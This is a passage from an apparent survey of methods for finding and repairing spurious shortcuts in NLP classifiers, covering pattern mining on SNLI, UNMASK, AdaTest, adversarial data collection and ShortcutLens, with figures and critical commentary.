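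I(Z; Y) = Σ p(y, z) × log [ p(y, z) / (p(y) × p(z)) ]

Here z is 1 if a tree contains the branch and 0 if it doesn't, y is the label, and the sum covers every combination of their values. The ratio inside the logarithm is the same as in PMI, but mutual information also depends on how common the pattern is. A branch that occurs once therefore scores close to zero, however well it matches its label. Finally, the program merges high-ranking branches that have the same top symbol and the same most frequent label. This turns man/woman, boy/girl and dog/cat into one pattern, which Friedman and colleagues named "subject antonym" (an antonym is a word with the opposite meaning).

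### Patterns in four datasets

The table lists some patterns that the search found in SNLI. The last two columns show a BERT classifier's accuracy on validation pairs that fit the pattern, meaning they have its usual label, and on pairs that break it. Shares and accuracies are percentages.

| Pattern | Example | Usual label | Training pairs | Share with usual label | BERT, pairs that fit | BERT, pairs that break it |
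|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied verb | walking/walking | Entailment | 1,326 | 68.4 | 98.6 | 83.6 |
| "There is" construction | a/there is | Entailment | 1,725 | 63.0 | 97.2 | 77.8 |
| Subject antonym | man/woman | Contradiction | 1,235 | 91.1 | 96.9 | 61.5 |
| Verb antonym | standing/sitting | Contradiction | 695 | 92.6 | 99.4 | 55.6 |
| Adjective antonym | black/white | Contradiction | 560 | 76.9 | 91.7 | 71.4 |
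| Definite article | a/the | Contradiction | 15,436 | 39.2 | 86.2 | 82.2 |
| Added adjective | –/tall | Neutral | 1,945 | 72.1 | 94.4 | 69.2 |

An odds ratio measures how strongly a pattern predicts its label. The training sample had about 65,000 pairs, divided equally among the three labels, so about 21,667 were contradictions and 43,333 were not. Of the 1,235 pairs with a subject antonym, 1,127 were contradictions and 108 were not.

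odds with the pattern = 1,127 / 108 = 10.4

odds without it = (21,667 − 1,127) / (43,333 − 108) = 0.475

odds ratio = 10.4 / 0.475 ≈ 22

(Using the table's 91.1 percent instead gives about 21.5.) The article pattern has an odds ratio of only 1.4 by the same calculation. It ranks among the top patterns because it is so common.

Friedman and colleagues checked whether the grammar improves on counting words. They relaxed the subject-antonym pattern so that "man" could occur anywhere in the premise and "woman" anywhere in the hypothesis. The number of matching pairs rose to 3,299, but only 66 percent were contradictions, which gives an odds ratio of about 4.2. When they required only "woman" in the hypothesis, the share of contradictions fell to 36 percent and the odds ratio to about 1.2, so a search for single words would barely have detected this pattern. In a dataset of question pairs from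 Quora, however, word pairs worked almost as well as the grammar.

For single texts, Friedman and colleagues used an ordinary probabilistic grammar. In film reviews from the website IMDb, it grouped "steven seagal" with the directors Ed Wood and Uwe Boll, and 95.5 percent of the 174 reviews containing names from this group were negative. It also found ratings such as "4/10" and "my grade: d". Negative reviews mentioned lengths of time, such as "90 minutes", almost three times as often as positive ones. In a dataset of subjective and objective sentences, phrases like "his wife" and "his father" predicted "objective". The subjective sentences in that dataset came from reviews and the objective ones from plot summaries.

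One of the Quora patterns is probably a false alarm. The grammar has a vocabulary of 20,000 words and replaces all others with the same "unknown word" symbol, so "What is instagramtop.com?" and "What is bestmytest.com?" become identical. All 38 training pairs of this kind are labeled "not a duplicate". BERT splits rare words into pieces, so the two names remain different in its input, and these pairs don't train it to label identical questions "not a duplicate".

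### Whether BERT uses the patterns

Friedman and colleagues tested twelve patterns in SNLI, and BERT did worse on the pairs that break the pattern in every case. The gap was largest for verb antonyms, where accuracy was 99.4 percent on contradictions and 55.6 percent on everything else.

The second figure is based on very few examples. The training set contains only 50 pairs that break the verb-antonym pattern, and the validation set is about a quarter of the size, so it should contain about a dozen. RoBERTa scored 66.7 percent on the same pairs. Both scores would exactly fit a set of nine pairs, with BERT getting five right and RoBERTa six. Such pairs may also be unusual or mislabelled, which would make them hard for any model.

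To get more evidence, Friedman and colleagues automatically edited validation pairs by inserting patterns from the grammar. Each pattern went into pairs whose correct label differs from the one that usually accompanies the pattern. The program made one or more edited versions of each original pair.

| Edit | Premise | Edited hypothesis | Correct label | Label the pattern suggests | Sets | Error rate (%) |
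|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More general noun | "A man is smoking at sunset." | "A person smoking a cigarette." | Not entailment | Entailment | 389 | 21.8 |
| Opposite adjective | "Two black dogs splash around on the beach." | "The dogs are playing with a white ball." | Neutral | Contradiction | 281 | 71.1 |
| Added adjective | "A man taking photos of nature." | "A sad man is taking photos of a wedding." | Contradiction | Neutral | 1,470 | 45.6 |

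The error rates are averages over three BERT models and include only pairs that the model had labelled correctly before the edit. They are somewhat inflated, because a pair counts as an error if even one of its edited versions elicits the label that the pattern suggests. An error rate of 71.1 percent means that this happened for 71.1 percent of those pairs, and the error rate on individual edited sentences may be lower.

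A smaller experiment is more convincing because it has controls. Friedman and colleagues took ten SNLI contradictions with opposite adjectives and simplified them by hand. In one pair, the premise was "a dog running down a white path" and the hypothesis "a black dog running down a path". The correct label is neutral, since the dog could be any colour, but BERT predicted a contradiction. It made the same mistake on nine of the ten pairs. On 40 control pairs, which had only one of the adjectives or applied both to the same noun, it made no mistakes. BERT apparently predicts a contradiction when the two sentences contain opposite adjectives, whichever nouns they describe.

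This rule was hard to train out of the model. Friedman and colleagues tried DRiFt, which gives more weight to training examples that a simple classifier gets wrong when given only the grammar's patterns. The error rate fell from 21.8 to 13.0 percent for general nouns and from 45.6 to 29.4 percent for added adjectives, but only from 71.1 to 68.7 percent for opposite adjectives. They suspect that the training data contain too few pairs that break this pattern for reweighting to help. If so, developers would have to collect more such pairs.

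### The cost of parsing

To find the most probable tree, the program has to consider every way of dividing a sentence into parts. The work grows in proportion to n³ for a sentence of n words, and to n³ × m³ for a pair of sentences with n and m words. Doubling the length of a single sentence therefore multiplies the work by 8, and doubling the length of both sentences in a pair multiplies it by 64.

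Friedman and colleagues used only pairs in which n × m is below 225, such as 14 words with 16. About 80 percent of SNLI pairs and 70 percent of Quora pairs meet this limit. Learning the grammar and parsing one dataset still took 12 to 24 hours on four graphics processors. A 40-word premise with a 20-word hypothesis would need about 46 times as much computation as the pair of 14 and 16 words, so the method is impractical for many tasks that compare a question or claim with a long passage.

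A single tree also has to fit both sentences. This is reasonable for SNLI, where many hypotheses are lightly edited captions, but less so for pairs of sentences with very different structures.

*Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues, 2023) describes PREMISE, a program that searches, without a grammar, for combinations of words that separate a classifier's correct predictions from its errors. It chooses among them by minimum description length, which favours the set of patterns that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting the length of the patterns themselves. This excludes near-duplicates, which add more length than they save. But a shortcut mostly gives right answers on data like the training data, so a search that starts from errors will find few caused by the shortcut unless someone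 supplies examples on which it fails.

### Patterns written as code

The synchronous grammar can find many copied words, such as walking/walking, but it cannot state the overlap rule from HANS as one pattern, because the rule concerns how many words the sentences share. A line of code can count the shared words. In *UNMASK*, an August 2026 preprint, Chidaksh Ravuru and Shashank Srivastava had GPT-4o propose patterns as short Python expressions, each of which is either true or false for a given text. One is true if the hypothesis has more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise.

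GPT-4o received 5,000 examples from MNLI, with equal numbers for each label, in batches of 40 with the labels removed. For each batch, it could propose up to five patterns that recur in the examples but aren't essential to the task. The instructions mention word overlap and length ratios as things the code may measure, so their appearance in the results is less surprising.

The 125 batches produced 625 candidates, and removing those with nearly identical descriptions left 395. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether each piece of code matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones. This left 301 patterns, and merging those that applied to mostly the same examples reduced them to 172.

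A language model could also judge directly whether a pattern is present, but Ravuru and Srivastava found this less reliable than using code. On ten test patterns, Qwen3-32B agreed with the code 93.9 percent of the time, but only 84.8 percent when a pattern combined several conditions.

### Filtering out coincidences

The next stage uses the labels. For each pattern and label, the program counts how many examples have both, only one or neither. Fisher's exact test then gives the probability, or p-value, of finding at least as strong an association if the two were unrelated. With 172 patterns and three labels, there are 516 tests. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 26 of them would be significant by chance even if no pattern were related to any label.

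The program therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k/516, and accepts the first k associations. On average, at most about 5 percent of the accepted associations should be false.

The program runs these tests on 70 percent of the examples, then retests the successful patterns on the other 30 percent. A pattern must have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 both times. The program also discards patterns that occur in over 90 percent of the examples with the label, since these may be part of what the label means. It groups patterns that tend to occur together, keeps the best from each group, and ranks the rest by a score that combines odds ratio, frequency and the share of matching examples with the label. The top ten go on to the next stage.

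Haraguchi and colleagues had no such safeguard against lucky candidates for rules like "soon → neutral".

### Testing the patterns by editing the text

To find out whether a classifier uses the patterns, Ravuru and Srivastava first check whether it predicts the associated label unusually often when a pattern is present but the correct label is a different one. All ten MNLI patterns passed this check on both BERT and RoBERTa. A model could still behave this way because of something else in those texts, so the program goes on to make counterfactual edits:

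1. It picks an example that contains the pattern and has the associated label.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the text to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The instructions forbid it to swap in synonyms that happen not to be on the pattern's word list.
3. The program runs the pattern's code to confirm that the pattern is gone.
4. Qwen3-32B labels the new text without knowing the intended label. If its answer differs, GPT-4o tries again, up to a limit.
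5. The classifier processes both versions, and the program computes the change in its probability for the associated label:

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

If BERT gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.92 before an edit and 0.81 after it, Δp is −0.11, a fall of 11 percentage points. The program confirms a pattern if the average fall is more than 3 points and has a p-value below 0.01. The table shows the results for MNLI, with BERT's average changes in percentage points.

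| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Δp | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
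| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
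| Words like "all" or "never" in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

The test confirmed nine of the ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa, with the same outcome for each pattern in all three training runs of each model. The paper's introduction gives an odds ratio of 2.86 for the single word "never", but its results give that figure for a list of 21 negation words.

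Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last row as proof that a strong correlation in the data need not affect a model. The evidence for this is weak, and it would be safer to call the pattern undecided. They had only 27 edited pairs, and they estimate that a test of that size had a 34 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they measured. The average fall of 7.4 points is close to those for several confirmed patterns. Relative to the variation between pairs, the effect is slightly larger than the one for negation words (0.32 against 0.28 standard deviations), which they could confirm because they had 421 pairs.

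### What else an edit changes

Removing a pattern usually changes other things. To leave no more than two shared words in an entailed pair, GPT-4o has to reword most of the hypothesis or premise, and BERT might lose confidence in any heavily reworded text. A comparison with equally large edits that keep the pattern would show how much of the 15-point fall comes from the rewording itself.

An edit may also change the correct label. A reviewer checked 50 of the accepted NLI edits and judged that five had moved the correct label towards "neutral", for example by changing "never" to "rarely". A good model should then become less confident in the old label. If BERT's probability for that label had fallen from 1 to 0 on a tenth of the edits, the average would have fallen by ten percentage points from this alone, more than the whole effect for negation. The actual distortion is probably much smaller,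 since the reviewer considered all five cases borderline.

An edit can also remove too little. In the paper's example, "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form" becomes "Hindu and Buddhist temples cannot use the pagoda form". The code counts the negation pattern as removed because "cannot" isn't on its list, but the sentence is still negative. If BERT reacts to "cannot" as it does to "not", the test will underestimate how much BERT relies on negation.

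That edit removed four of the ten patterns at once, and each of them got credit for the result. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that Δp measures the effect of a whole edit, so it sets an upper limit on what any one pattern contributes.

### Effects on HANS

The patterns can also help repair a model. In the "product of experts" method, a small model learns to predict the label from the confirmed patterns alone (nine for BERT, six for RoBERTa), and the main model trains alongside it. Examples that the patterns already explain then add little to the main model's training, which pushes it to learn something else. After training, developers use only the main model.

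The best version of this method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.58 points, from 52.41 to 64.99 percent, while accuracy on MNLI fell by at most 1.2 points. On HANS pairs where word overlap is misleading, accuracy rose from 9.5 to 55.5 percent. On misleading subsequence pairs, such as "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced", it rose from 1.4 to 19.3 percent. RoBERTa started at 74.48 percent on HANS overall and gained 4.08 points.

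Much of this improvement may not depend on larger patterns. With the simplest version of the method, the nine confirmed patterns raised BERT's HANS score to 63.84 percent, while ten single words chosen by PMI raised it to 60.49 percent. A list of single words cannot express overlap, yet this one gained about 8 of the 11 points. On the misleading overlap pairs, the larger patterns scored 54 percent and the PMI list 40 percent, but the larger patterns' three training runs ranged from 37 to 75 percent, and the PMI list had only one run. The HANS results are encouraging but provide only weak evidence that a richer search leads to a better repair.

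### No confirmed shortcuts in sentiment analysis

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same search on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDb. The top ten patterns in each set were lists of opinion words, such as "superb" and "excellent", with average odds ratios of about 5. Five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDb patterns occurred often enough to test by editing, and the test confirmed none of them. The average change in BERT's probability was 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDb.

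They expected this result, because opinion words are genuine features. An edit that removes "superb" but keeps the review positive has to leave or add some other sign of approval, and a good classifier will respond to that. By contrast, a hypothesis can still contradict its premise without any negation word. The test is well designed in this respect. But the paper's appendix also describes the opinion words as correlations that the models have learned to ignore, which doesn't follow, because BERT may rely heavily on "superb" and equally heavily on whatever replaced it.

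BERT may still have shortcuts for sentiment despite this result. The search tested only 13 patterns, and none involved a name like "Spielberg". Wang and colleagues and Chew and colleagues had both found words in SST-2 that annotators accepted as shortcuts. The IMDb list also lacks numerical ratings. In Friedman and colleagues' data, 416 negative reviews and 13 positive ones contained a low rating, which gives an odds ratio above 30. Either GPT-4o never proposed this pattern or a later stage dropped it, perhaps because the ranking favours patterns that occur in many reviews.

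### Toxic comments

The search gave different results on CivilComments, the collection of online comments. It again selected ten patterns, this time from 1,695 candidates, and all ten predict "toxic". Six contain words for religious, racial or sexual identities. Together these six cover every group that human annotators had marked in the data except "male" and "female", or six of the eight, although the program had no access to those annotations. The other four patterns concern racism and sexism as topics, frequent use of "you", interjections, and insults such as "idiot".

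The editing test confirmed all ten patterns on both models when the edits could remove several patterns at once. When each edit had to remove one pattern and keep the rest, BERT's result for interjections was no longer significant. Insults had the largest effect, with an average fall of 66.8 points on BERT. This conflicts with the idea that the test screens out genuine features, because an insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic. Perhaps BERT depends on insults so much that it misses hostility expressed in politer words, which would be a weakness. But a developer who treated every pattern on the list as a shortcut would train a toxicity filter to pay less attention to insults such as "idiot".

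To measure how much the patterns help, Ravuru and Srivastava divided the test comments into 16 groups by identity and label, such as toxic comments that mention Christians. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate. They then applied deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the network's final layer on a balanced sample. For each pattern, the sample has equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments with and without it. The table compares their patterns with lists from simpler searches, all tested on BERT.

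| Source of the patterns | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 58.97 | 92.59 |
| PMI | 64.80 | 90.44 |
| Language model's candidates without filtering | 65.10 | 89.71 |
| PMI with UNMASK's statistical filter | 68.19 | 90.51 |
| UNMASK, nine patterns | 71.84 | 90.99 |

The full method had the highest worst-group accuracy, 71.84 percent, slightly above the 70.1 percent that Kirichenko and colleagues reported in 2023 using identity labels assigned by people. Developers of a toxicity filter could therefore avoid paying for such labels. The method's lead over the next-best list, filtered PMI, is less certain because the 71.84 figure leaves out the interjection pattern. With all ten patterns, accuracy was 70.67 percent, give or take 2.79 points between training runs, which overlaps with the range for filtered PMI.

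With the product-of-experts method, the order was reversed. PMI's list of insults reached 69.34 percent, and UNMASK's patterns reached 65.96. For all eight identity groups, UNMASK's patterns made BERT more accurate on harmless comments (by up to 6.1 points) and less accurate on toxic ones (by up to 5.9) than the average of the three simpler lists. Averaged over the 16 groups of comments, the methods were within 0.6 points of each other. People who run a website might still prefer UNMASK's patterns if they worry most about deleting harmless comments about gay or Black people, or PMI's list if they worry most about leaving abuse online.

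### Patterns that are hard to write as code

Ravuru and Srivastava say the main limit of their approach is that a short expression can test for words, lengths and counts, but not for topic, style or meaning. For example, if most of the sarcastic reviews in a dataset were negative, their search would miss the pattern because no list of words would capture sarcasm. This would happen even if GPT-4o noticed the pattern and described it perfectly in English.

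*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes a way for a program to measure how concepts go together in a dataset without relying on particular words. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-describes a language model's internal state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features respond to a recognisable concept. The paper mentions a feature that Kantamneni and colleagues found in 2025, which predicted whether a person or an AI had written a text. It responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation, a pattern that may well not hold for other texts. Unlike a line of code, which can be read directly, a feature can't be judged until someone works out what it responds to.

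*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) introduces BEE, a method that looks for spurious correlations in a classifier's weights and names them. Unlike a search that starts from errors, it needs no examples on which the shortcut fails. In experiments on images, text and medical data, the correlations it found persisted through fine-tuning of the whole model. Weights can reveal an association that a model has stored, but a tester would still have to change inputs to find out how often it decides a prediction.

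## The case for combining people and machines

Anyone who reads UNMASK's list of possible shortcuts for toxic comments can see that insults don't belong on it, but might never have thought to test interjections. A third group of researchers therefore wants programs to propose many candidate shortcuts and people to decide which ones matter and where to search next.

In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) argue that dividing the work this way saves effort. A language model can write hundreds of tests quickly, but many are invalid. A person writes tests slowly but can tell almost at once whether one makes sense.

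### How AdaTest works

Their tool, AdaTest, keeps tests in a tree of folders called topics. Each test combines an input with an expectation, for example that a sentiment classifier should not label "I am a racial minority" negative. Each test also has a failure score, such as the classifier's probability for "negative", which is high if the classifier fails the test or comes close to failing. A round of testing has five steps:

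1. The program picks seven tests from the current topic, favouring high failure scores, and lists them with the highest scores last, because the end of a prompt influences a language model's output most.
2. GPT-3 writes the next item on the list. The program repeats this, typically 25 to 150 times, to get many new tests.
3. The program runs the target model on the new tests and sorts them by failure score.
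4. The tester reads the top few, accepts the valid ones and files them in the topic or in a new subtopic.
5. The program builds its next prompts from the enlarged set of accepted tests.

Tests that the model nearly fails lead to suggested tests that it does fail. In one session, a tester first accepted "This is not good", for which the classifier's confidence in "positive" was 0. The next two suggestions were similar complaints about a pizza and Thai escargot, and the confidence rose to 0.28 and then 0.60. It reached 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

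The tester's judgement matters because the program also ranks bad tests highly. In a session on sensitive topics, GPT-3 generated a test in which "I'm tired of being silenced" should not count as negative. The tester ignored this test because the sentence is a complaint.

### Failures found per minute

Ribeiro and Lundberg asked ten people with experience in machine learning to test Microsoft's sentiment service and the sentence completions of GPT-2, an older language model. For each topic, participants had eight minutes with AdaTest and eight with CheckList, in random order, and started from four tests that the model passed. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, not counting invalid tests and near-duplicates.

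Some of these failures were in areas where the published CheckList tests had found almost none. The service labelled "I really liked this place" positive but "I really like this place" neutral, so a template with the verb in the past tense would have missed the error. Leaving out near-duplicates is reasonable, but it removes most of what a template produces, and eight minutes is a short time to design one. The fivefold gain measures quick exploration and may not hold for a team that spends a week on a test suite.

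The second study had 24 participants without technical training, half progressive and half conservative. They looked for political comments that they considered fit to post but that Perspective, a widely used toxicity filter, labelled toxic. They first typed their own comments for five minutes while the filter's score updated at every keystroke, then used AdaTest for ten minutes. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest.

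Everyone used AdaTest second, so practice may explain part of the gain. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could account for a factor of at most 2.5, based on how much people improved between their first and second topics without AdaTest. Even then, a fourfold gain would remain.

### Repairs that create new shortcuts

AdaTest also has a second loop, in which the developer fine-tunes the model on the failed tests and searches again. Ribeiro and Lundberg found that the first repair often created a new shortcut. After they trained a RoBERTa classifier to stop treating neutral statements about immigration as negative, it labelled nearly everything about immigration neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". They found this error through the next round of suggestions and added examples to correct it.

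One experiment compared training with AdaTest to training on CheckList templates, using a model that detects duplicate questions. Both versions were trained on six topics and tested on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. The original model was right on 44.4 percent of the pairs. Training on templates lowered this to 32.9 percent, and training with AdaTest raised it to 53.8 percent. On ordinary question pairs, both retrained versions lost less than one point.

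The AdaTest examples were more varied than the templates, which could explain the difference. But models trained only on the first round of AdaTest examples also tended to get worse on other topics, so the repeated searches probably helped too.

### AdaTest++

Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, thought that AdaTest gave testers too little control. Testers could choose the first examples, but after that they depended on suggestions that were "similar" in a way they couldn't see. In AdaTest++, they can ask for tests in their own words, such as "Write sentences about friendship". A diagram of the topics shows how many tests the model has passed and failed in each, and testers can label unclear cases "Not sure".

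AdaTest++ also offers prompts with blanks to fill in, based on how six experienced researchers of algorithmic harm tested a sentiment classifier. After the classifier labeled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, one researcher guessed that it would misread any sentence with a happy first half and an unhappy second half. Another suspected that the word "too" led the classifier to label sentences negative. These guesses are candidate shortcuts, which a list of failures alone does not provide. To check one, a tester can keep part of a sentence constant in the prompt and have the language model vary the rest.

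Six employees of a technology company then used AdaTest++ for half an hour each. Three looked for bias against social groups in Microsoft's sentiment service, and three looked for wrong answers from a question-answering bot based on GPT-3. On average they found 0.83 failures per minute. Earlier AdaTest users had found between 0.6 and 2, though with easier instructions. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the new features helped people find more failures. The participants relied heavily on the language model, which generated 80 percent of the failures in the sentiment service and 64 percent of those in the bot.

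The sentiment service labelled "He was born into a poor family" negative and the same sentence with "wealthy" positive. It also labelled the phrase "Old testament" positive. The bot invented restaurants in Seattle and cited the Bible when asked for proof that the earth is round. One participant tested arithmetic because a children's maths textbook happened to be nearby. The six participants created 27 topics between them, only two of which overlapped, so another six people would probably have found many more kinds of failure.

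Rastogi and colleagues also noticed confirmation bias among participants. One asked for sentences that show bias against Mormons. Such sentences are hostile anyway, so a negative label would not reveal whether the word "Mormons" had any effect. Testing that would require harmless sentences about Mormons, ideally compared with the same sentences about another group. Two others suspected that the bot was bad at arithmetic and didn't save the questions it got right, so nobody can calculate its failure rate or tell which sums are difficult for it.

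### Writing examples until the model fails

In adversarial data collection, people write the tests and the model only answers them. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used this method to build ANLI, the difficult dataset on which Haraguchi and colleagues later tested their rules. A crowd worker received a passage and a label and wrote a hypothesis that fitted the label. The worker then saw the model's probabilities and kept writing new hypotheses until the model was wrong or the worker reached the limit of five attempts in the first round and ten in later rounds.

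Two other people checked each hypothesis that had fooled the model, and a third settled disagreements. After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the new examples and started again.

| Round | Model to fool | Examples collected | Apparent errors (%) | Verified errors (%) | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18,946 | 29.7 | 18.3 | 3.4 |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | 47,460 | 16.6 | 8.1 | 6.4 |
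| 3 | Several RoBERTa models | 102,859 | 17.5 | 8.6 | 6.4 |

Workers also explained why they thought the model had failed. One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. The hypothesis was "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field", which the passage entails, but the model answered "neutral". The worker suspected that the word "believed" had made the statement seem uncertain. Like the guesses of the AdaTest++ experts, this explanation would need testing on other sentences.

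ANLI avoids the artifacts of SNLI and MNLI but has some of its own. RoBERTa trained on the hypotheses of those two older datasets scored between 29 and 33 percent on ANLI's hypotheses, which is no better than chance. Adding ANLI's hypotheses to the training data raised the scores for the three rounds to 49.7, 46.3 and 42.8 percent. RoBERTa scored 73.8, 48.9 and 44.4 percent when it also read the passages, so the passages improved the scores only slightly in the last two rounds. Nie and colleagues conclude that those rounds are extremely difficult.

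Training on ANLI did not remove the negation and word-overlap shortcuts either, which are two of the best known in NLI. On the stress tests that Liu and colleagues used for inoculation, it raised RoBERTa's accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1 to 80.6 percent. Accuracy on the negation test only rose from 61.9 to 62.2 percent, and on the word-overlap test it fell from 67.9 to 67.4 percent. Nie and colleagues nevertheless list both among the tests for which ANLI is particularly useful. Workers earned a bonus for any verified error and had no reason to look for a particular shortcut. Numbers played a part in 38 percent of the first-round examples that an expert analysed.

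*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the method into a public website for four tasks. Writers can see which words most affected the model's prediction, according to integrated gradients, which is some of the evidence an automatic search would use. People fooled the models in 33 to 44 percent of the examples, depending on the task. The 33 percent for NLI is hard to reconcile with ANLI's overall rate of 9.5 percent, because the Dynabench total includes only about 1,000 more examples than ANLI.

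Four rounds of this process produced a hate-speech classifier that scored 94 percent on HateCheck, a separate suite of diagnostic tests. But the method is expensive. An ANLI example cost about a dollar to write and check, compared with about 50 cents for an SNLI example.

It is less clear that training on such examples helps in general. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) gave crowd workers the same passages and randomly assigned them to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool a similar model, ELECTRA, or ordinary questions. RoBERTa trained on questions that had fooled BERT gave exactly the right answer to 49.2 percent of new questions of that kind, compared with 42.9 percent after training on ordinary questions. But on ordinary questions it scored 67.9 percent, compared with 74.4 percent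 after ordinary training. Models trained on the adversarial questions also usually did worse on 12 other datasets. Examples that fool a model are useful for finding its faults, but they are not a balanced sample of the questions it will receive.

### Searching the data and showing experts the results

Zhihua Jin, Wang and colleagues (2022) built *ShortcutLens*, a tool that searches a dataset for shortcuts and then lets experts explore what it found. They built it with the developers of SpaCE2021, a Chinese test of spatial reasoning on which simple models had done suspiciously well. Those developers had been looking for shortcuts by reading difficult examples that models got right, guessing which words had helped, and counting how often those words appeared.

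ShortcutLens lists every pattern made of one word or of two words a fixed distance apart. A pattern can also specify a part of speech instead of a word, so "temple left" falls under "noun, left". For each pattern, the program computes coverage, the number of examples that contain it, and productivity, the share of those examples that carry its most common label. It drops patterns that score low on either measure and groups the remaining patterns that differ only in words of similar meaning. Experts see the results on a chart, where they can open a pattern to see its variants and read the matching sentences. They can also check how a model's accuracy would change if they removed those sentences.

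In SpaCE2021, the pattern "noun, left" occurred in 143 examples, and 87 percent of them had the same label. Nine models averaged 96.3 percent on the 15 of these examples that were in the test set, compared with 69.2 percent on the whole test set. Another pattern, "in two", seemed to have nothing to do with the task. One of the developers read the matching test sentences and saw that they were all variants of a single original sentence. He decided to balance the labels among variants of the same sentence in future, which he would not have thought to do from the counts alone.

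The evaluation is weak. It consists of two case studies, both by experts who co-wrote the paper, and interviews with eight outside experts. Jin and colleagues showed the outside experts one of the case studies and asked them to follow the same steps on the same dataset. All eight said the tool helped, but the study did not compare it with their usual methods.

One of the outsiders also misinterpreted a pattern involving the word "side". A model's accuracy on the matching sentences was higher than the pattern's productivity, and the expert took this as proof that the model exploited the pattern. But a model that always gave the pattern's usual label would have an accuracy equal to the productivity. To score higher, the model must have got some of the exceptions right, so it was also using other information.

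### Dependence on the starting point

When each round of tests builds on the last, later tests can stay close to the first ones. In Ribeiro and Lundberg's study of experts, participants received their topics in advance, and the people who tested the sentiment service with AdaTest++ started from 13 topics. Both studies measured how quickly people find failures within a topic, but not how likely they are to discover an unexpected topic, such as the names of film directors.

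AdaTest has some protection against this. When it chooses examples for a prompt, it adds random noise to their scores, skips some at random and avoids any too similar to those already chosen. It can also suggest new topics, but Ribeiro and Lundberg say that suggestions outside all existing topics may often be poor. A tester could start with a wider range of topics by using the patterns found by a data search, such as UNMASK's or ShortcutLens's.

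In adversarial data collection, people can also get stuck on one type of test. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) predicts that writers will eventually concentrate on whatever kind of reasoning is hardest for the model they are testing. Kiela and colleagues recommend having people write tests against several different models at once and keeping the tests from earlier rounds.

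The model that suggests tests also has gaps. Rastogi and colleagues warn that its suggestions are less diverse than the real world, and the question-answering bot in their study ran on the same GPT-3 model that proposed the questions. If GPT-3 never suggests a topic, AdaTest++ won't test the bot on it unless the user asks. But people's unaided ideas can be even narrower. Ribeiro and Lundberg asked a bilingual speaker to find English-to-Portuguese translations that gave someone the wrong gender. The speaker's own sentences combined 15 subjects with 11 predicates, all about relatives and jobs, and revealed 4 errors. With AdaTest, the speaker found 32 errors involving 30 subjects and 27 predicates.

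One of their case studies comes closer to measuring what human guidance adds. A software team was building a model to recognise tasks in emails, such as "I will run the experiment tomorrow". The team had already tested it with CheckList and used GPT-3 to write extra training data. One member then spent about three hours repairing the model with AdaTest, which used the same GPT-3. The table shows F1 scores on two new datasets.

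| Extra training data | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 54.4 |
| Written by GPT-3 at the team's request | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| From AdaTest | 77.3 | 76.5 |

The gain of about 11 points over the team's earlier GPT-3 data is large, but people had also guided the creation of that data. The comparison sets repeated rounds that respond to the model's errors against a single batch of examples, so it doesn't isolate the value of human judgement. It also covers only one team, which had learned from its first attempt.

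### Failures that are really wrong labels

Sorting tests by failure score moves mistakes in the tests to the top. Suppose GPT-3 suggests 100 tests with two possible labels, 10 of them have the wrong expected label, and the target model is right 95 percent of the time. On the 90 valid tests, the model will make about 4.5 errors. On the 10 invalid ones, it will give the true label about 9.5 times, and each of these correct answers will look like a failure. About two thirds of the apparent failures will be false alarms. With a model that is right 99 percent of the time, the share rises to more than nine tenths.

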